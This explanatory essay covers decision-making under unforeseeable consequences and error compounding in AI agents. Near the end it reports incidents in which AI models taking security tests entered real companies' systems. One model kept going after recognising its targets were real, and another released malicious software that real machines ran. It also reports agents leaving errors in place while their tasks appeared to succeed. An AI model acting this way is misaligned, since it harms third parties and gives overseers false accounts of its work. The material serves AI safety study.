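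Bracketing usually favours acts with near-term benefits, since those are easier to predict. Greaves has instead recommended responding to complex cluelessness by choosing projects for their long-run effects from the start. Friederich doubts that this helps, because serious attempts to shape the distant future are also hard to predict and liable to backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals, for example, might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

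### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Unawareness means that we can't list all the possible outcomes of an act, as we have so far assumed we could, even if their probabilities were vague. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that we can't conceive of many of the futures our acts might lead to, and that our intuitions about which act is better don't account for these futures precisely enough. He concludes that someone who cares about all consequences equally should suspend judgement about which strategy is better overall.

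We can represent the missing possibilities by adding a single entry to the list for "anything else". Kollin and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide how probable this entry is, so our probabilities should be very imprecise. Even an improbable entry can leave us unable to say which option is better. Suppose a change has an average advantage of 1 across the outcomes a planner has listed, and she gives "anything else" a probability of 5 per cent. If the change's average advantage under "anything else" could be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000, its overall advantage lies between about −49 and 51.

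Greaves could show that the stories about the old lady cancel because she could describe each one and match it with its opposite. Nobody can check that possibilities we haven't thought of also come in matching pairs, so we can't use the same reasoning to conclude that they are as likely to favour one act as the other.

Other critics question what DiGiovanni requires. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026) notes that, on his account, preferring one act means expecting that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rank it higher. It points out that we might form this expectation indirectly, as a patient can expect a better-informed doctor to favour a treatment without knowing what it does. But doctors have a record of results, and nobody has a comparable record of correct judgements about the next thousand years.

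A more practical reply is that people who act on their best guess will do better than people who refuse to compare their options. In *The Learning Trap*, dan.pandori (2026) observes that the debate over this reply has not moved beyond an exchange of intuitions.

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* treats the problem as one of limited thinking time. If large considerations tend to occur to us before small ones, we can work out when to stop thinking, because the remaining considerations are unlikely to reverse our conclusion. Suppose the first consideration favours a change by 8, the second counts against it by 3, and each later one is at most half the size of the one before. The later ones can't total more than 3, so they can't reverse the advantage of 5. But large considerations may not come first. Charity evaluators assessing bednets began with the deaths prevented and left out the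 effects on population, which may be far larger.

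## When is not knowing the consequences a reason for caution?

Someone who can't predict where a changed step will lead can't predict where the original plan will lead either, so this uncertainty alone is no reason to keep the plan. If taking the 8:10 bus affects who is born in the next century, so does taking the 8:00 bus or staying home. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes the same argument against laws that require regulators to avoid uncertain risks, because every option open to them, including doing nothing, carries such risks.

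Ignorance alone is therefore no reason to prefer either the plan or the change, even when we know less about the change than about the plan. Suppose a shopkeeper's plan would earn her 10 for certain, while a change would earn her 0 or 20 with equal probability, which gives the same average. If she needs 5 to pay the rent, she should keep to the plan, but if she needs 15, only the change could earn her enough.

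### Waiting for the survey

When an act can't be undone, there can be reason for caution even for people who care only about the average outcome. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, studied such acts. If more will be known later, postponing the act can be better, even when it is expected to do more good than harm and the delay has drawbacks.

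Suppose a landowner is thinking of draining a marsh. With probability 0.6 she gains 10 from the new farmland. With probability 0.4 the marsh turns out to have protected her other fields from floods, and she loses 12. Draining it now is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

She could instead wait a year for a survey, but she loses 1 in harvest if she then drains the marsh. If the survey shows whether draining is safe, she drains only when it is, which is worth 0.6 × (10 − 1) = 5.4. If the survey shows nothing, draining a year late is worth 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, and she would have done better not to wait.

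| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Drain now | 1.2 |
| Wait for a survey that reveals the truth | 5.4 |
| Wait for a survey that is right three times in four | 2.75 |
| Wait for a survey that reveals nothing | 0.2 |
| Drain now, if she can restore the marsh for a total loss of 1 | 5.6 |

Waiting for the survey is better than draining now even if the survey is right only just over 60 per cent of the time. But if she can restore the marsh cheaply, she should drain it at once, because she would learn as much by draining it as by waiting.

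Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, states that an investor should go ahead with a project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. If the survey is perfect, the landowner should wait unless a year's delay would cost her more than 8.

The gain from keeping a choice open is its option value, which economists measure in two ways. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that one measure is the value of learning to someone who has already decided to wait. For the landowner with the perfect survey, this is 5.4 − 0.2 = 5.2. The other measure, which determines whether she should wait, is the net gain from waiting instead of acting now, 5.4 − 1.2 = 4.2.

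Option value can favour changing a plan as easily as keeping to it. If a ten-year plan includes draining the marsh this spring, the cautious choice is to depart from the plan. Precautions can be irreversible too. A sea wall that turns out to be unnecessary can't be resold. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that the costs of a policy may be as hard to recover as the benefits it protects, for instance when the money is spent on equipment with only one use.

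The argument also gives no reason to worry about effects that nobody will learn about in time. The traveller cannot find out which bus leads to better people being born in 2150, so waiting on the platform for an answer would be like waiting for the uninformative survey. The minister who wants to move the dam, by contrast, can find out more about soil, fish and migration before pouring any concrete, though probably not about how a town will develop over eighty years.

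Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that rise in proportion to the investment. Economists have since disagreed about how far it extends. Suppose a firm buys machines now and hires workers after it learns the price of its product. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning leads the firm to buy fewer machines, but otherwise it may buy more. In 1980, Larry Epstein took cases like this as evidence that the result often fails. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher reply that having the fewest machines does not always leave a firm most flexible. They also show that some conditions that earlier papers had called necessary for the result are only sufficient, so the result can hold without them.

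The result has exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it fails for people who strongly prefer to have similar amounts in each period. Someone who expects good information later may feel safer about the future and so hold back less for it now. Narain and colleagues think the exceptions they found are special cases that probably don't matter in practice.

### If doing harm is worse than allowing it

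Unforeseeable effects might call for caution even if nobody will ever learn about them. In the previous section, the good and bad stories about helping the old lady cancelled out because harms and benefits counted equally, but many people think harms count for more. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) describes a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide. Most people think it would be wrong for her to run over someone on a narrow path to reach them, even though the five will die if she stops.

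We can explain this judgement only if the reasons against doing harm are stronger than both the reasons against allowing an equal harm and the reasons for providing an equal benefit. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that these two principles together forbid almost everything we do.

Suppose that driving to the supermarket changes which people are later born, and so eventually harms 1,000 people and benefits 1,000 others by the same amount. If a harm the driver causes counts twice as much as an equal benefit, the total is 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. Had she stayed at home, different people would have been born, and we can again expect 1,000 harms and 1,000 benefits. But she would only have allowed these harms, so each counts once and the total is zero. The groceries aren't valuable enough to make up the difference of 1,000, so under this rule she should stay at home and do as little as possible.

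MacAskill and Mogensen compare this to shaking a sealed box of enchanted dice for a dollar, when a low roll will save a life and a high roll will kill someone. People who accept the two principles would refuse. MacAskill and Mogensen think it absurd to refuse to go shopping, and they present the argument as a problem for the principles. Even if the argument were sound, it would be a reason only for inactivity, not for the traveller to keep to her plan, because the planned journey causes unforeseeable harm just as the changed one does.

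Staying still may not avoid doing harm either. If an earthquake throws a man on top of a woman, and he lies there while she suffocates, most people would say that he killed her. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that they don't know exactly why this counts as doing harm, so they are not fully confident that their argument implies that we should stay still.

Lenman's solution is to ignore effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that there is no sensible place to draw the line. If the line were a fixed probability, someone who could ignore a tiny chance that pressing a button would kill one person could also ignore the same chance that it would kill a million.

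Another response is that we are not responsible for what other people freely choose to do. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the example of an arms dealer who sells weapons to a dictator who would otherwise buy them elsewhere. The dealer seems to share responsibility for the harm, although someone else chooses to do it. A commenter on *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers this a poor comparison. The commenter argues that causing something, in the relevant sense, means making it more likely. On this view, carbon emissions caused recent floods in Lisbon because they made such extreme weather more likely, while many other events only changed when and where the rain fell. Similarly, the shopper's trip doesn't make fatal crashes more likely, even if it changes who dies in them.

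*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) limits the principle itself in a related way. On this view, doing harm is no worse than allowing it if the behaviour does not raise anyone's risk of harm in advance. The shopper may therefore go out, and the traveller may take either bus. A minister who moves a dam above a town raises the risk to particular people, so he still needs a justification.

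MacAskill and Mogensen had already answered a similar reply with an imaginary ambulance, adapted from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Its computer prevents it from braking for a pedestrian if stopping would cause at least two patients on board to die. Buying the ambulance improves the survival chances of everyone in town, yet many people would think it wrong to use. The case is difficult for Unruh too, unless we apply her test to each collision instead of to the purchase.

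The forum critique argues that MacAskill and Mogensen never show that harm should be given enough extra weight over benefit for their argument to work. Most people who accept the two principles think it permissible to have children, although every child will cause and suffer many harms. If an ordinary life contains far more good than bad, the good may justify the harm even when harm counts double. But this reply works only if an act can be permissible without being the best available. If the trip leads to 3,000 benefits and 1,000 harms, its total is 3,000 − 2,000 = 1,000. Staying at home would allow just as many of each, but harms that are only allowed aren't doubled, so its total would be higher, at 3,000 − 1,000 = 2,000.

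MacAskill and Mogensen prefer to accept that people should devote their lives to improving the distant future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The hoped-for benefits of such work are as large as its unforeseeable harms, so the argument no longer rules it out. They concede that this is extraordinarily demanding. The forum critique objects that this response fails even on their own assumptions, because a longer human future contains more harms as well as more benefits. If harms count for much more, nobody should try to make that future more likely.

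### Precautions also carry risks

Environmental law has a rule for unknown effects, the precautionary principle. In the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Some later versions are much stronger. Sunstein quotes a 1998 statement by scientists, officials and activists that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The president of Friends of the Earth told the US Congress in 2002 that risky activities should stop until evidence shows that the damage will not occur.

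Sunstein accepts the weaker versions. People buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire, and a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves serious attention. He objects to the strong principle, which he says "leads in no direction at all". For example, a rule against creating any uncertain risk to health would forbid a regulator both from approving a new drug and from refusing it. Approval may harm patients through side effects that nobody has found yet, and refusal may leave others to die of a disease the drug would have cured.

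Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle seems to give clear advice only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, notice dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to believe that nature is harmless until humans interfere. They also forget that regulation has side effects. As a result, governments differ in which risks they are cautious about. European governments have been more cautious than the US about hormones in beef, while the US has been more cautious about mad cow disease.

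The same bias can favor a plan. Once people think of the plan as the normal course of events, they can see what they might lose by departing from it more easily than what they might gain.

Sunstein's objection doesn't defeat the argument from option value, because that argument weighs the losses from waiting against the risk of acting on the same scale. The landowner with a perfect survey waits because 5.4 is more than 1.2, but she would drain the marsh now if she lost 9 by delaying a year. For the weak principle, Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Slight evidence of harm might justify more research, better evidence a public warning, and strong evidence a restriction.

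### One model making many decisions

A single step does not seem to deserve more caution because an AI system, rather than a person, chooses it. If both would send the same lorry down the same road, the consequences are the same and equally predictable. It does make a difference when the system makes many such decisions, quickly and in the same way.

When a process runs faster, there is less time to learn of a mistake before it affects many cases. Suppose that a mistaken rule goes unnoticed for five working days. A clerk who applies it to 10 cases a day gets 50 wrong, while a system that applies it to 10,000 a day gets 50,000 wrong.

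Copies of one model can also share an error. Suppose that each of 1,000 decisions is off by 1, and is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the total is typically about √1,000, or 32. If all 1,000 are identical, the total is 1,000. More generally, for n errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, the typical total is

√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

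Even a correlation of 0.01 between errors raises the standard deviation of their total from 32 to 105, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 318. The average total is still zero. Correlated errors therefore call for extra caution only if one large failure does more damage than the same errors spread out, as when every bank sells the same asset on the same day.

Researchers call the widespread use of one model "algorithmic monoculture", an idea from a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises it, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than less precise but independent judgements would.

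Using models from different companies may not restore independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two existing collections of results to compare the wrong answers that language models gave to multiple-choice questions.

| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | If they picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
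| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. On Helm, when one Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. Shared mistakes also make it less reliable to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model as the judge, it marked shared mistakes as correct and so overrated models weaker than itself.

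How worrying these figures are depends on what we compare them with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that there is no neutral standard of independence. Some questions are harder than others, and a tempting wrong answer may mislead people as well as models, so both can share more errors than random guessing would produce. The table therefore shows that the models share errors, but not that they share more than human experts would. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes earlier work showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models disagree about individual cases. Where that is true, an organisation can reduce shared errors without losing accuracy.

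Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs, in which every firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, 75 per cent would get none. Part of this gap is harmless, because good judges would also agree that some applicants don't suit the job. Kim and colleagues cite Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg's argument that a shared model can help applicants on average, because firms still hire about as many people and the applicants the model favours can choose between several offers.

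Caution about AI has drawbacks too, because the alternative is usually a slower decision by a person who also makes mistakes. Suppose people get 5 in 100 cases wrong, independently of one another. Over 1,000 cases, that is about 50 errors. Suppose an AI system has a 2 per cent chance of a flaw that makes it wrong in every case, and otherwise makes no errors. It averages 20 errors, but it makes either none or 1,000 at once. If harm is proportional to the number of errors, the system is the better choice. People are better only if 1,000 simultaneous errors do more harm than 2,500 separate ones, since 2 per cent of 2,500 is 50.

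Trying the system on 10 cases first could improve on both. If it gets them wrong, people handle the other 990. The average then falls to about 1 error, with 0.2 from the trial and 1 from the people who take over when the system fails. But this works only if the mistakes show up before the remaining cases need a decision. If the 1,000 cases are patients who need treatment tonight, or if a wrong decision takes ten years to show, the trial results come too late to use, and the delay may harm the people who are waiting.

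## What happens after an AI agent takes one wrong step?

An AI agent often works through a long task with nobody watching who could take over if it fails, so the harm from its first mistake depends on whether it can recover by itself. Many agents learned to act at least partly by copying people, which gave them little practice at recovering.

In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a system learns to predict what an expert would do in the situations the expert met. Suppose it learns to steer from recordings of a good driver who keeps to the middle of the lane. The recordings contain hardly any views from the edge of the road. If the system makes a slight error and drifts towards the edge, its camera shows something it rarely saw in training. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong too, and another error takes it even further from anything the driver did.

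### Ten or a tenth

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a system copies an expert for T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. In the situations the expert meets, it picks a wrong action with an average probability of ε per step, so the chance that it leaves the expert's course at some point is at most εT. In the worst case it leaves at the first step and never gets back, and all T steps cost 1. The expected extra cost is then

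εT × T = εT²

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this is 10. The bound for a slightly wrong model grew with the number of steps in the same way.

A system that can recover from a wrong step does much better. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra cost is then at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In the same example, with u = 1, this bound is 0.1. For this to hold, the expert must be able to correct a mistake at little extra cost, and the learner must copy the expert as well after a mistake as before one, because ε now measures the learner's errors in the situations its own actions lead to.

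Ross and colleagues designed a method, DAgger, to meet the second condition:

1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains on the record.
2. The learner does the task and makes its own mistakes.
3. The expert looks at each situation the learner reached and says what she would have done there.
4. The learner trains again on all the records so far, and the process returns to step 2.

When the learner drifts to the edge of the road, the expert labels each of those views with the steering that leads back. After several rounds, the learner has seen many examples of how to recover from the edge. Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert, and it beat earlier methods on both. But an expert has to judge every situation the learner gets into, which can take a lot of work. The learner also has to make mistakes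 during training, which is safer in a racing game than on a real road.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that learning from recordings alone need not go badly on long tasks, although Ross and Bagnell's bound had seemed to suggest that it must. The argument uses the chance that the learner departs from the expert at least once in a run. Up to the first departure, both are in the same situations, so this chance is the same whether we measure it on the expert's runs or the learner's, and it doesn't depend on how badly the learner copes with unfamiliar situations. If the learner never departs, it gets the same reward as the expert. The expected loss is therefore at most the chance of a departure multiplied by R, the largest total reward possible in a run.

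A longer run gives the learner more chances to depart from the expert, but if the learner applies the same rule at every step, a longer demonstration also contains more evidence about that rule. For this case, Foster and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of any departure that falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and doesn't depend on the length of the run. The learner has to train with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes it more the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. Language models train with the same loss. If the total reward for a run is at most 1, making the task ten times as long leaves the bound on lost reward unchanged. If every step can earn a reward of 1, the bound becomes ten times as large, compared with a hundred times in the older analysis.

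The older bound is still correct for a learner whose error rate stays at ε however long the task is. The newer one assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the learner can represent the expert's rule exactly. If the expert's choices are partly random and every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues also prove that asking the expert for corrections, as DAgger does, doesn't improve results in general without further assumptions. Corrections can still help if the learner needs a separate rule for each step, and perhaps if it can't copy the expert exactly. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with total rewards scaled to the same range, learners did no worse on longer tasks.

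A chess program can copy an expert's move exactly, but a robot can't copy a steering angle exactly. It departs slightly from the expert at every step, so the argument about the first departure no longer helps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if disturbances die away both when the machine is left alone and when the expert controls it, because the learner's corrections can amplify them. If the expert's corrections shrink a disturbance by a fifth at each step, but the learner's imperfect copies of them enlarge it by a fifth, an error of 0.001 grows to about 9 after 50 steps.

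Their proof uses two machines that can't be told apart from the demonstrations. Corrections that steady one of them destabilise the other, so a learner that copies the expert closely risks destabilising the machine it actually has. Doing nothing would keep either machine steady, though it would imitate the expert poorly. In a simulation of such a machine, taking random actions and taking no action both produced larger errors at first than any learned policy, but those errors didn't build up, and by the end they were smaller than those of every policy learned from the expert. The manager of the chaotic insect population could keep it on target with tiny corrections because she knew how it would respond to them, but this learner doesn't know how its machine will respond.

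These are worst cases, and they apply mainly to learners whose actions vary smoothly with what they observe. In the simulation, policies did better when they carried out four or eight actions before taking a new observation, much like the robots that did well when they carried out 25 actions at a time. Demonstrations also work better if they show the expert returning from many different positions. But if disturbances grow by themselves, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from watching an expert can rule out exponential growth.

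### Keeping a running total

Language models choose from a fixed set of words and parts of words, so in this respect they are more like the chess program than the robot. But they can also fail at long tasks made of easy steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. It has about an even chance of completing 69 steps at p = 0.99, and 693 steps at p = 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that tiny gains in accuracy can therefore make much longer tasks possible. They then tested whether p stays the same as a task goes on.

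Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the models answered without writing out any reasoning. Nearly all of them were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Each new total was checked against the model's own previous total, so an earlier error didn't make later turns count as wrong.

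The models may have performed poorly because the conversation had grown long, or because it contained their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct history, the largest models were nearly perfect. Every model made more new errors as the share of errors in the history rose, and larger models were no less susceptible. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and tentatively suggest that a model trained to produce likely text will continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. If so, the mechanism differs from the one in the steering example, where the training data included too little of what follows an error.

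Explicit reasoning removed the effect in this task. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were equally accurate on turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting old turns from the history also helped models that don't reason, though this is possible only when the task doesn't depend on those turns. Telling models to check their earlier work had mixed results, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

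Reasoning also let models do more additions in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could do 2,176 additions with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models are from 2025.

Adding numbers is much simpler than what agents usually do, so Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that the failure resembled self-conditioning in about 20 per cent of the failed runs on general research questions, 33 per cent on online shopping and 48 per cent on simulated household tasks. They warn that it is hard to say objectively which step in such a run was wrong.

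A later experiment suggests that reasoning doesn't help with every kind of error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports 1,920 trials in which one of an agent's tools failed once, at a chosen step. Whether the agent noticed depended on how the fault appeared, and silent errors were harder to catch. Models trained to reason noticed fewer faults than their counterparts without that training. They took more actions but recovered no better overall. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model does well on the running total if it ignores its earlier answers, but to find a silent fault it has to question the information it received earlier.

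### Do newer agents repair their mistakes?

Models released in 2026 are still less likely to finish longer tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides long computing tasks into segments. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88 per cent of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74 per cent. Claude got through six segments in 47 per cent of its runs, and GLM in 16 per cent. The paper's average is the constant rate that would give the same final result, so these figures necessarily fit the formula pᵗ (pass rate p over t segments) and can't show whether trouble in one segment makes trouble in the next more likely.

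A later step can also be correct in itself but produce a wrong answer because it builds on an earlier wrong result. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, calls this a "cascade error". Together, cascade errors, memory lapses and confusion over which version of the data to use made up between 52 per cent (GPT-5.4) and 69 per cent (Kimi-K2.6) of a model's failures.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop applications and found 1,403 errors. The agents corrected 725 of these without help, often within a few steps. In 172 of those cases, nothing in the record showed that the agent had recognised its mistake. For example, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages for no reason and then pick the right product. The agents recovered from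 55 per cent of errors on the desktop tasks and 33 per cent on the web tasks, but different models did the two sets, so the gap may not be due to the tasks.

Duan and colleagues also report that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from a later one of the same type. This effect is roughly the opposite of self-conditioning, and may occur because the record now contains a successful repair as well as a mistake. They conclude that people should step in when the agent is unlikely to recover from an error, and otherwise let it continue.

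Many of these errors were visible on the screen, such as text typed into the wrong box. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) studied errors that are easier to miss. For example, if an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, the system still reports success. They collected 129 such errors from agents' own attempts at customer service and other tasks, restored the situation just after each error, and had 12 models continue from there. A model counted as fully recovering only if it undid the error, damaged nothing else, finished the task and, where there was a user, told them what had gone wrong.

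The best model did this 16 per cent of the time without help, and 27 per cent with a description of the error and guidance on repairing it. Some failures were unavoidable, since Dokme and colleagues showed that 15 of the errors couldn't be fixed. They showed that 57 could be, and couldn't determine whether the other 57 were fixable. On 18 fixable errors in customer service, GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered from 13 when it had the guidance. Llama-3.3-70B undid 10 of the same 18 but never fully recovered.

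In one set of tasks, telling models that they had made an error, or even which action was wrong, made almost no difference, but repair guidance raised the number of corrections from 10 to 70 in 228 runs. Models sometimes undid their own repairs later. In another set of tasks, agents left the error in place in 40 of 84 successful runs, including some in which they never reversed a duplicate payment. A developer who checked only whether agents finished their tasks would have missed these errors.

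The gap between Duan and colleagues' results and these is therefore less surprising than it looks. Agents often recover when the next screen shows that something is wrong, but seldom when the system reports success. The second study also required much more of agents than a correction.

Skill at recovering from errors is partly separate from skill at the task. *Recovery-Bench* starts agents from the histories of failed attempts, and reports that GPT-5 did comparatively better from these than from a fresh start. Planning ahead may also help agents recover. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested systems in predictable environments. Those that chose each step by how good it looked at the time rarely recovered from an early error, while those that compared whole courses of action recovered no matter when the first error came.

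Better models alone may not solve the problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are worse at finding without outside feedback.

Some researchers are training models to recover from their mistakes, in a way that resembles DAgger without the expert. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen and Gao (2026) have a model continue from the opening of one of its own failed attempts at a reasoning problem towards a valid solution, then train it on the results. They report large improvements. *ReflectPO* (2026) uses rewards to train agents on longer tasks, and claims more cautiously that they learn to recover "to some extent".

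An agent that understands its mistake may still have to deal with its effects. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) proposes returning the agent's environment to an earlier state while letting the agent keep a note of what went wrong, and finds that this improves average results on three benchmarks. The method only works when the earlier state can be restored, which is usually possible for a file or a test database but not for a message that someone has read.

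The number of steps an agent takes is a poor measure of how much it has permanently changed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent's own workspace.

### An open connection

On 30 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the real computer systems of three organisations during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each test asked a model to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test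 environment Anthropic was using.

The first departure from the plan was therefore a human mistake, and the models acted on the false belief it gave them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model entered real systems. In four of these, the fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 entered the real company's systems, took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

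In another run, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that it meant for a fictional company. The software was publicly available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that the model didn't know existed. The model then used login details it collected there to get further into the company's systems. Someone who had studied only typical runs would have had little reason to expect this.

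The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its targets were real in all four of its runs, but never stopped because of it. Mythos 5 noted early on that releasing the software would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that everything was simulated and never revisited the question. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model, the newest of the three, worked out that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic says this fits the idea that more advanced models respond better, but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

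Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because it saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. This is the company's account of its own tests, and when it published the statement it was still discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is hard to blame the connection alone for Opus 4.7's decision to continue after it recognised that a target was real.

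The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until late July. It says that checking the connections before the tests, or watching the runs as they happened, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. The two organisations it had reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to contact the third.

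## Can an AI system be made to limit effects it cannot predict?

Anthropic could say in one sentence what its models should have left alone: every computer outside the test. Most tasks have no such simple boundary. An AI system whose only goal is to filter spam could achieve it by shutting down the internet. A designer can forbid that, but has to think of every such harm beforehand. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest penalising the system for changing the world much in any way, so that nobody has to list the bad changes. The system would maximise

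U = u − μR

Here u measures how well the system does its task, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. R is an impact measure, a formula that scores how much the world differs from one in which the system never came on. To give that world a real probability, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine sending the "on" signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

### When every act gets the highest penalty

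The difficult part is defining R. Suppose R is the share of the world's air molecules that end up somewhere they otherwise wouldn't have been. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, almost any act eventually changes where almost all of them end up.

Filan (2019), in *Test cases for impact regularisation methods*, describes a system that has to cool a data centre. It can do nothing, cool the centre normally, or bring on an ice age, which would cool it more efficiently. With some invented numbers:

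| Option | Task score u | R, counting molecules | R, using average temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cool normally | 8 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Bring on an ice age | 10 | 1 | 1 |

If R counts molecules and μ is 5, doing nothing scores 0, cooling the centre normally scores 3 and causing the ice age scores 5, so the system chooses the ice age. If μ is 20, the scores are 0, −12 and −10, and the system does nothing. No value of μ makes it cool the centre normally, because normal cooling and the ice age always lose the same amount.

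AI safety researchers call this problem chaotic permissiveness. Once almost any act brings the maximum penalty, the penalty can't discourage anything worse. Filan suggests ignoring individual molecules and looking at averages over whole regions. Using the values in the last column and μ = 5, the options score 0, 7.95 and 5, and the system cools the centre normally.

### Comparing forecasts

Armstrong and Levinstein's repair has two parts. The first is to describe the world by a long list of coarse features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange and the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io. They want millions or billions of these, so that no system could gain great power without disturbing some. The second is to compare the probabilities of these features instead of their actual values. With V for the features and v for a possible set of values,

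R = the largest value, over all v, of |P(V = v, if on) − P(V = v, if off)|

Nobody has to measure the features, because the system estimates the probabilities itself.

Suppose a hurricane will hit one of ten regions, each with probability 0.1. The system's ordinary work disturbs the air, which may well change which region the hurricane hits. But if the system can't foresee which region that will be, each region's probability is still 0.1 and R is 0. If the system steers the hurricane to region 3, that region's probability rises to 1 and R is 0.9. The same test would distinguish the changes that Hakim and Agrawal computed to redirect Hurricane Fiona from their random changes.

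R therefore depends on how well the system forecasts. Armstrong and Levinstein think it helps that a system has difficulty predicting chaos, because this keeps accidental effects from looking deliberate. A system that could forecast the hurricane's path in both cases might find that normal cooling moves the hurricane from region 7 to region 3, and would then give that accident an R of 1. They also worry that a system could change how it makes its own estimates, lowering R without reducing its effects. They consider the argument that it would not want to do this, but don't find that argument fully reassuring.

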